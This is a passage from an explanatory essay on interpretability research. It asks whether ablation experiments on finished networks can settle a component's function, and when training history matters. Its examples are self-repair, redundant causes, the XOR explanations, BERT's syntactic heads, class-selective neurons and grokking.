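This doesn't apply to every weight in a network with normalisation layers. In GPT-2 small, these layers rescale the residual stream, to which many components contribute, so halving one head's output still reduces its share of the total. Some newer models also normalise the queries and keys that a head compares to compute its attention weights. In those models, the size of the matrices that produce the queries and keys is a poor guide to the head's importance.

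### One loss for the whole network

Even if training does select in some sense, it uses one loss for the whole network rather than a separate loss for each head or neuron. Philosophers of neuroscience have discussed a similar problem. Researchers often train a network on a task that people can do, find that its activations predict brain activity, and conclude that the brain does the task in a similar way because evolution or learning optimised it for the same thing. Elber-Dorozko objects in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that not every capacity of the brain comes from an optimising process of its own.

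Some capacities are side effects. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and proposes a radiator as a model of how it works. The radiator heats just as well, but the scientist has missed that the bulb's heat comes from a mechanism designed to produce light.

Other capacities are useful but too narrow to have been optimised separately. Our ancestors benefited from telling zebras from tigers, so on a selected-effect account this could be a function of the brain. But their brains adapted to recognise many kinds of things, so we wouldn't expect them to have a separate mechanism for these two animals. A network trained only to tell them apart might check whether the animal is black and white, but that test wouldn't help someone who also had to distinguish zebras from chess boards.

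The same caution applies to components, because researchers tend to describe a head by the task they tested it on, and that task may be a small part of what shaped the head. Like "tells zebras from tigers", "detects repeated names" could correctly describe a useful ability that was never a separate target of training.

Elber-Dorozko leaves open the possibility that some parts of the brain were optimised separately. Some birds, for example, have a brain-stem system that compares when a sound reaches each ear, and a model built for that one task describes it well. One kind of evidence for distinct functions is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. Interpretability researchers can look for the same pattern with ablations. If removing one head harmed the model's handling of repeated names but not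 of repeated code, and removing another head did the opposite, it would be more plausible that training had shaped the two heads for different jobs. This would not be conclusive, because two heads that training shaped for the same job can later come to make different contributions.

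## Whether experiments on the finished network settle a component's role

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, a and b, and both equal 1. If a researcher ablates the component that supplies a, the output stays at 1 because b is still 1. Ablating only the component that supplies b also leaves the output at 1, but ablating both makes it 0. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the entire output.

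The researcher could correct this mistake without a training record by ablating both components at once. On the causal-role view, a component's function depends only on the finished network, so the evidence for it can always be found there. But researchers can run only a small fraction of the possible experiments, and several accounts of a component may fit the results. A training record might then help them choose among those accounts.

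### Redundant causes

Ablation relies on the idea that a component contributes to a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this idea leads researchers to miss components in predictable ways. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the idea seems to imply that neither rock broke it.

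Ablating a neuron can have little effect even if no other neuron is an exact substitute for it. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 9 to a later neuron, whose activation is s / (1 + s) for a total signal s. The activation is about 0.95 with both signals and 0.90 with one. Ablating either neuron lowers the activation by only about 5%, but ablating both lowers it to zero.

The two neurons may respond to different things. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. If every test question contains both kinds of term, neither neuron will seem to matter much. Testing the model on questions that contain only one kind would show what each neuron does.

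Trained networks often have a lot of redundancy, since developers can remove many weights with little loss of accuracy. However, Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found components in a large language model that work like the two rocks. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them measurably changes the output.

If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. A variant occurs in language models, where interpretability researchers call it self-repair.

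### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, other heads contributed more to copying the right name, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers when a model recalled facts. They were surprised that the effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so trains the network to work without them.

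The early studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on the full range of training text. Later components usually compensated for only part of the removed head's effect. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Researchers have identified two mechanisms that can make an ablation understate a head's contribution. In the first, no other component takes over the head's function. Instead, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit to the right answer and everything else contributes 4.5. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream by a tenth, the normalisation layer scales up what remains by a factor of 10/9, and 4.5 logits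 become 5. The total falls from 5.5 to 5, so the head appears to contribute only half a logit. In the second mechanism, a few neurons that normally erase part of the head's output erase less once the head is removed.

*Copy Suppression*, a study of one attention head, measured how much each later component contributes to self-repair in the name task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares a component's effect on the right name's lead before and after the ablation of three Name Mover Heads:

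share of self-repair = change in this component's effect / total change in the effects of all later components

If a head lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 1.5 logits before the ablation and by 0.5 afterwards, its contribution has changed by +1. If the changes across heads add up to 2.5, this head accounts for 40% of the self-repair. In GPT-2 small, two heads that lower the right name's score accounted for 39% between them. They attend to the name more when the Name Mover Heads are intact, so they suppress it less when those heads are ablated. The Name Mover Heads normally make backup heads attend less to the name, so after the ablation the backup heads attend to it more and raise its score.

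*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "repair" is the right description. It treats an ablation as a push whose size depends on the value that replaces the component's output, and finds that components already oppose each other in the intact model. In the name task, all seven heads that follow the paper's rule for how the response varies with the push are counterweights, meaning that each opposes another component all the time, but less strongly when that component's output falls. A true backup would contribute little until the main component failed. The two accounts predict different behavior in the intact model, so researchers can test them without any training record.

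Experiments on the finished network can also find backups that ordinary ablation misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small except the three main Name Mover Heads, 141 in total, to see whether eight known backups would come near the top. When heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to 94% when they were ranked by how much that effect grew once the main heads were removed.

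An ablation can't show that a head is there to serve as a backup. In a model trained without dropout, no head was ever removed during training, so compensating for a missing head never lowered the loss. The head might have been useful for texts on which the main heads gave a weak signal, or its response to the ablation may be a by-product of how later layers work in general. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence for the hypothesis that each layer refines the prediction left by earlier ones. If that hypothesis is right, later layers would compensate for an ablated head even if training had never favoured such self-repair.

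### Effects that stop partway

A component can affect a later component without affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a head might activate a neuron that affects the answer and also trigger something that cancels the neuron's effect. Ablating the head would then hardly change the answer.

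Researchers often keep a component in a circuit only if ablating it changes the output by more than some threshold. An earlier study traced the circuit that a small language model, Pythia 70M, uses to continue a numbered list. The circuit was made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. One feature represented the idea of a next item, but nothing in the circuit fed into it.

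Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation, instead of the model's answer, as the result to explain. This revealed a chain of earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. In Cummins's terms, these features have a function relative to the model's capacity to recognise a sequence, even though a search based on the final answer had missed them. Such searches also find many features of little interest, such as one for numbers inside citations.

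### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether testing every component and every combination would lead to a single correct explanation. It uses networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

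One study tested every possible circuit in a network by removing everything outside the circuit and checking whether it still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. The study then interpreted each of these layer by layer, listing the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, by dividing each neuron's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Readings that differed only in swapping 0 and 1 counted once. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

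Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They took two ways to compute XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

They tried assigning the intermediate steps of each algorithm to different groups of neurons and tested each assignment with the interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues use. A total of 159 assignments passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

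As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both can be correct if the network carries the same signal twice, as in the example of a and b. Also, a circuit that computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed may not be what the intact network relies on. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed a test designed to check those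 steps.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so size by itself doesn't seem to remove the problem. In the small networks, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of a network's states and include a reason for leaving out any component.

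### Circuits that matter to every task

When researchers find that a circuit is necessary for a task, they often assume that it explains how the model does that task in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this assumption in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

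They extracted circuits at two levels. A coarse circuit consists of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (all the MLP neurons in a layer), while a neuron circuit consists of individual neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the effect of patching each unit and kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit contained every unit kept for at least half of the examples. They estimated the effects with EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to approximate the results of patching and so avoid a separate run for every unit.

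The first measure, reuse, is the average share of the units listed for each example that belong to the task's circuit. High reuse means that the model relies on mostly the same units across examples.

Their second measure is necessity. Removing any large set of units tends to harm a model, so they compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks:

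necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model is right 100% of the time before any ablation, 85% after the random ablation and 30% after the circuit ablation, the circuit's necessity is 0.55.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 percentage points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's, the gap is only 2 points.

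| Measure | Coarse, EAP-IG | Coarse, RelP | Neuron, EAP-IG | Neuron, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Coarse circuits were therefore consistent across examples but not specific to a task, while neuron circuits were task-specific but included few of the neurons that mattered in any one example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions. However, the two estimation methods differed in which units they included in a circuit. Their coarse circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks did.

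Some of the coarse results are close to inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them. Ablating nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so the lack of specificity is unsurprising. The two blocks outside the circuit are also too few to form a random set with the same mix of units. Comparing such a circuit with random sets may therefore make it look more necessary than it is. The specificity gap doesn't depend on random sets, and it was also close to zero in models whose circuits contained more heads.

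The neuron circuit for the name task was an exception, because ablating it didn't reduce accuracy. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across the sentences left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each individual sentence made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

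A component that matters to every task can still have a function in each of them, because a causal-role function is defined relative to a capacity. But a researcher who studies only one task may describe the component too narrowly. One head in Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the circuits for all six tasks. At the end of the prompt, it directs 47% of its attention to names in the name task, 34% to digits in addition and 47% to the true and false values in logic. A researcher who studied only the name task might call it a name detector.

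Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-1B. Eight came from the main stage of pretraining and two from after annealing, a final stage that uses selected data and a shrinking step size. For the name task, they used a larger circuit, based on the top 30% of units for each sentence. Its necessity was between 50% and 70% for almost the whole main stage but only 9% to 13% after annealing.

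The fall in necessity has several possible causes. The model has only 272 heads and MLP blocks, so removing a few at random greatly reduces its accuracy, and necessity also falls if random ablation becomes more harmful. Li and Subramani extracted a new circuit at each checkpoint and kept only units that appeared in the lists for at least 95% of the sentences. In a version based on the top 10% of units, reuse fell from around 20% to 7% after annealing, so the larger circuit may have contained fewer units by then. The model may also have spread the work over more components. The result therefore doesn't show that particular heads lost their role, but it does show that a researcher who had only the checkpoints from the main stage could be badly wrong about the finished model.

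### Features in untrained networks

Interpretability researchers often support a claim about a feature by showing that it responds to something people can describe. Automated measures of interpretability typically test this by having a language model describe what the feature responds to, then checking how well the description predicts the feature's activations on new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that such measures did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

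Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a direction in an untrained network can respond to a particular word or to several similar ones. But such a feature can't help explain how the network predicts text, because an untrained network can't do that, and training can't have kept the feature for any purpose. A good description of when a feature is active is therefore poor evidence of its function, whether "function" means what the feature contributes to the network's abilities or what training kept it for. This doesn't undermine experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on something the network can do.

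### From causal relevance to causal role

Even when an intervention has a clear effect, researchers still have to work out what the component was doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs.

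When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds can't sing normally. If researchers permanently destroy the region instead, singing suffers at first but then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so its effect exaggerates how much singing depends on the silenced region. Ablating part of a neural network resembles the sudden silencing, because later layers receive input that training never prepared them for and their weights can't adapt.

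Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where the effects of an intervention should appear and which later quantities should change or stay the same. If the component performed a different operation, the intervention might change the answer in the same way but affect the intermediate quantities differently.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with less control over what they study. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a new place, then reactivated those cells while giving the mice electric shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that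 the cells stored a memory of the place.

According to Mace, at least six proposed functions fit these results, and some are incompatible. For example, the cells might store the memory, or they might instead hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex. The researchers favoured storage partly because earlier studies had located memories in the dentate gyrus. The researchers also couldn't hold the rest of the brain circuit fixed, so the animals' behaviour depended on what every other part was doing too.

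Mace thinks neuroscientists do better with subtractive analysis, in which they design experiments to eliminate particular candidates. One group switched off the dentate gyrus when mice returned to a place where they had received shocks, and the mice still remembered it, so the region seemed to play no part in recalling memories. The group then let some mice explore a similar, harmless place before the shocks. With the dentate gyrus off, these mice froze less in the dangerous place, while mice without the earlier visit froze more than usual in the harmless one. The group concluded that the region helps mice tell similar places apart during recall.

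Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to find out what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. When they replaced these heads' output with output from other sentences, the position of the repeated name mattered more than which name it was. But subtractive analysis can only choose among candidates somebody has thought of, so Mace recommends varying experiments instead of relying on a few standard ones. This advice also applies to the name task, which uses a small set of sentence templates.

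### Narrowing the candidates

Those who think experiments on the finished network are enough can reply that most of these problems come from running too few kinds of experiment. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. The table applies this recommendation to three rules for combining two signals, each of which is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Both signals at 1 | Ablate one signal | Start with both at 0, activate one |
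|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules give the same output in the intact network. Under the first rule, ablating either signal alone has no effect, but activating either alone produces the full output. A researcher who ran both experiments would learn that each signal is sufficient and neither is necessary.

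Researchers can also hold the rest of a network fixed, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Suppose ablating a head lowers the right answer's score by 2 logits when later components keep their normal activations, but by only 0.8 when they can respond. The head's direct effect is then 2 logits, and the later components make up 1.2 of them through self-repair.

The main limit is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and researchers must test each one on many sentences. Mueller suggests adding components to a group one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds most to the effect. This can miss a pair whose members have no effect separately. Once researchers have found the main components, it is much easier to look for others that matter when those are removed, as the work on backup heads shows.

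Several explanations may remain even after more experiments. Méloux and colleagues point out that this might not matter if the explanations all support the same predictions and interventions. An engineer who wants to stop a model from making a mistake can use any explanation that correctly predicts what a change will do. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to say which algorithm the network uses.

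### Whether history would choose

A training record could help if the remaining explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet. For example, if the model learned a task before one of two redundant heads had formed, the other head was probably sufficient at that time. This would suggest testing whether that head is sufficient on its own in the finished model. But the test would be what decides between the explanations, and researchers could have run it without the record.

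If two explanations agree about the result of every possible intervention, the training record can't make one of them the true account of what the network does now, because networks with identical weights behave identically whatever their past. The record contains weights and data but doesn't list the logic gates a network implements, so old checkpoints also need explaining, and each may have as many explanations as the finished network.

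Training history can distinguish between components when the question is why training shaped them. Suppose that in the network whose output is the larger of a and b, the correct output was always 1 and a was always the larger signal until a reached 1. While a is larger, a small change in b doesn't affect the output, so this task gives b a gradient of zero. The task therefore strengthened only a, and b must have reached 1 for another reason, perhaps because it was necessary for a different task.

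In the finished network, a and b play the same causal role in this task, and either can produce the output alone. On the selected-effect account, if training can give components functions at all, producing this output is one of a's functions but not one of b's. Experiments on the finished network might show that it uses b for another task, but not that training on this task never strengthened b.

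## Structures that form early and later stop mattering

Researchers sometimes find a component that responds to something easy to describe, ablate it and see almost no change in what the network does. Even if no other component is making up for the loss, they may still wonder why training produced it. In "Interpretability Creationism", Saphra suggests that such a component could be vestigial, meaning that it was once useful, or a side effect of training that was never useful. It may also have been scaffolding, which training needed to reach the final solution but the finished network can run without. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra gives the human chin as a possible side effect and compares scaffolding to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings.

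A vestigial structure has no function in the finished network on the causal-role view, but on the selected-effect view it can keep the function that earlier training gave it, unless only recent selection counts. Training can't keep scaffolding for what it will make possible later, because the gradient reflects only the current loss. Any selected-effect function scaffolding has must therefore be something useful it was already doing.

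### Telling the explanations apart

Ablating the structure in the finished network can't distinguish these three explanations, because it would do little harm under any of them. Researchers also need to ablate the structure at an earlier checkpoint or train a new network without it.

| Explanation | Ablation in the finished network | Ablation at an early checkpoint | New training run without the structure |
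|---|---|---|---|
| Vestigial | Little harm | Harm | Slower progress at first, similar final performance |
| Side effect | Little harm | Little harm | No difference |
| Scaffolding | Little harm | Possibly harm | Worse final performance |
| Still in use | Harm | Harm, if it has already formed | Worse final performance, unless training finds a substitute |

A structure can be both a vestige and a scaffold, and the experiments that test for each can mislead. For example, an ablation can make a vestigial head look important. Suppose a head adds 3 to a signal and a later component has learned to subtract 3. Together they have no effect, but ablating the head alone leaves the signal 3 too low. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, warn that a network might rely on this kind of cancellation. Ablating both components would reveal it, but a researcher would first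 have to guess which components to pair.

Training a new network without the structure can also give an ambiguous result. If the network performs badly, it may have needed the structure to learn, or it may need it at the end of training. Researchers can tell these apart by suppressing the structure during only part of training. Suppression does harm early in training if the structure is scaffolding, and late in training if the network still uses it.

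### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In models like BERT, some attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" while another links "builds" to its object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

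Two studies of finished models had already suggested that the structure mattered. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues observed that specialised heads attend to grammatically related words. The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that permanently removing such heads damaged performance more than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues considered this evidence weak, because the attention pattern could have been a side effect, and removing the heads could have done damage even if they were vestigial, if other components had learned to cancel their output.

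The structure was measured by how well attention predicted grammatical relations. For each relation, the measure used the head that was best at finding the related word, then calculated how often these heads were right overall. BLiMP tested grammatical ability with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

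Chen and colleagues first compared 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained from different seeds. Models with more of the structure had no lower loss and were no better at grammar, as one would expect if the structure were a side effect. But Saphra, who took part in the study, points out in her essay that the differences between seeds may have been too small to affect performance.

Chen and colleagues next looked at whether the structure or the grammatical ability came first. Five of the 25 models had public checkpoints, but these were too far apart to tell, so the team trained BERT again from three seeds, using a more recent copy of Wikipedia because they didn't have the original training data. In every run, the structure formed abruptly at around step 20,000, just as the loss began to fall steeply. The structure then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy jumped while the loss was still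 falling. This order fits the hypothesis that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but some other change could have caused both.

To test the hypothesis, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives the averages for three seeds.

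| Training run | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP accuracy | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at prediction and grammar, which is strong evidence that the structure isn't just a side effect. Promoting it made both the structure and the grammatical ability appear earlier, as expected if the ability depends on the structure. But these models ended up much worse at predicting words, so strengthening a useful structure can still harm a network.

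The penalty in the suppression experiment stayed on until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed the structure to learn grammar or to use what they had learned. It also applied to strong attention between related words in any head, so it may have blocked other useful processing. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured. The pruning result suggests that finished models do use the specialised heads, though it is open to the objection about cancellation. Overall, the evidence suggests that the structure is more likely still in use than vestigial.

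Chen and colleagues also tried lifting the penalty at different points. When they lifted it after 3,000 steps, the structure formed earlier and more strongly than usual. At step 100,000 these models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones, but by step 300,000 the difference had disappeared. The early advantage may be exaggerated, since they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000 of the several durations they tried.

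While the penalty was on, the models' loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, apparently because they had learned to use words further away in the text. This drop came earlier than the one in ordinary training, so Chen and colleagues infer that the grammatical structure competes with this other strategy. When they kept the penalty on well past that point, the structure no longer formed abruptly after they lifted it, and the models remained worse at prediction. A structure that is useful later can therefore interfere with other learning early on, which ablating heads in the finished model would not reveal.

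### Neurons that respond to one class

Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond much more to one class, such as cats, than to others. It is natural to assume that the network uses these neurons to recognise the class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this preference as follows:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

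A neuron with an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Earlier studies ablated selective neurons in trained networks and reached conflicting conclusions. Leavitt and Morcos point out that these networks had learned with the neurons in place, so ablating them can't show whether the network needed to learn selectivity. They instead added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded the network's average selectivity, and trained 20 networks from different seeds for each setting.

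In a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Still stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% in the worst case.

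On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, ResNet20 could lose about 95% of its selectivity with only a 2% change in accuracy. In VGG16, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about 1%.

The networks might have avoided the penalty by spreading selectivity over several neurons, so that a direction in activation space could respond to cats even if no single neuron did. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity and found that its selectivity had also fallen.

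Of the three networks tested, only ResNet18 performed better when researchers prevented it from developing highly selective neurons, though Saphra described the improvement to Quanta Magazine without that qualification. The experiment shows that training can produce a network with less selectivity, but an ordinarily trained network may still depend on its selective neurons.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied the training process to find out why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without much of it. They trained ten copies of the network ResNet-50 on the ImageNet collection of photographs for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Most of ResNet-50's layers belong to four successive groups. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. In the first three groups, it fell over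 the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last group, which is close to the output and has to help separate the classes.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective, and compared this with ablating them in random order. In two of the first three groups, removing selective neurons did clearly more harm in early epochs than later, and the pattern was weaker in the other. Random ablations did about the same amount of harm throughout training. These results suggest that selectivity is partly vestigial, since the most selective neurons contributed more early in training than at the end. But at every epoch in these groups, ablating the most selective neurons did less harm than ablating a random set of the same size.

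To find out whether the early selectivity was also scaffolding, they applied a strong penalty to the first three groups at different times:

- Networks with the penalty from the start were much less accurate, and never recovered while it stayed on.
- Networks with the penalty from epoch 1, or from any later starting point up to epoch 5, were about as accurate as ordinary networks.
- Networks with the penalty for only the first four epochs were less accurate at first but had recovered by epoch 20.

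Networks trained without a penalty during the first epoch apparently needed very little selectivity in these layers afterwards. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical for successful training. However, networks that lacked it for four epochs still recovered, which weakens this conclusion because it shows that they could learn what they needed after the first epoch. Once the penalty ended, they may have gone through a selective phase later than usual, or improved without one.

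The strong penalty might also have done harm by disrupting training in some other way. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs lowered accuracy too, and both changes made the networks predict some classes too often at first. A penalty one twentieth as strong made little difference even when applied from the start, which helps reconcile the result with the earlier finding that networks can learn well with reduced selectivity.

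Both studies concern selectivity as a general property. Ranadive and colleagues reported averages for groups of layers, so their results don't show that the selective neurons in a finished network are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch. A researcher who finds a cat neuron in a finished network therefore can't conclude that this neuron is vestigial.

### A mechanism that training removes

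Training can also remove a mechanism that the network no longer needs. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7 because 120 is 7 more than 113. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

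Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For inputs a and b, the score for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms like this:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The network uses five values of k, each of which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. When c is the right answer, every term equals 1, its maximum. For wrong answers the terms partly cancel, so the right answer gets the highest score.

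This gave them a way to examine earlier stages of training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how badly it then did on the training pairs. A network that has memorised its answers hardly needs these frequencies, but one that adds angles can't do without them. They found three phases:

1. Up to step 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies.
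2. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more harm, although the network's ordinary performance barely changed. The new mechanism was taking over from memorisation.
3. From step 9,400 to step 14,000, the memorising mechanism disappeared and the network began to generalise.

The sum of the squared weights fell sharply in the third phase, which suggests that weight decay removed the memorising mechanism. Someone who saw only the finished network's weights could not tell whether it had always added angles for every pair. Without the training history, they would miss a mechanism that the network once relied on entirely. With a vestigial structure, the risk is instead that they attribute a function to a mechanism that no longer has one.

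How quickly leftover mechanisms disappear depends on the training settings. In this experiment, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, more than 30 times as fast as in the earlier example. At that rate, an unused weight halves in about 700 steps, and about 1% of it is left after the 4,600 steps of the third phase. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok at all. So although their result shows that training can remove a leftover mechanism, it is poor evidence that leftovers vanish from large models.

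Weight decay can remove a mechanism when another does the same job with smaller weights, whichever formed first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a 2023 explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and the outcome depends on how efficient each is under weight decay. The explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general solution it had already found.

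The removal in Nanda and colleagues' network may have been incomplete. The embedding, which turns each input number into activations, had a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. The finished weights don't show whether this frequency was once useful, was never useful or helped the others to form. Checkpoints could show whether the network relied on it earlier, but only new training runs could show whether it helped the solution form.

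### Newer language models

These experiments, from 2020 to 2023, used networks that are small or have older designs. Some of the results held in closely related networks. Ranadive and colleagues got a similar result when they suppressed selectivity in two smaller ResNets, and Nanda and colleagues found grokking with other clock sizes and numbers of layers. Biderman and colleagues still cited the syntactic attention result in 2026 as evidence about how grammar develops, but their citation is not a new test of it.

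More recent research has found components that lose importance in larger models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, a model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" might make it more likely to choose "are". They used public checkpoints of Pythia-1b, which has about a billion weights, and of ten smaller Pythia models trained from different seeds.

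Pythia-1b had learned the agreement task by step 2,000, when it was right on 99% of sentence pairs. It was right on 95% at the end of training, at step 143,000. Over the same period, two attention heads that had controlled agreement lost their importance. The circuit also tended to need fewer neurons at the subject of the sentence, though the decline wasn't steady. To account for at least half of the effect on agreement, Yao and colleagues needed the top 42 neurons at step 8,000, the top 21 at step 18,000 and the top 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a similar loss of importance for some strong early induction heads.

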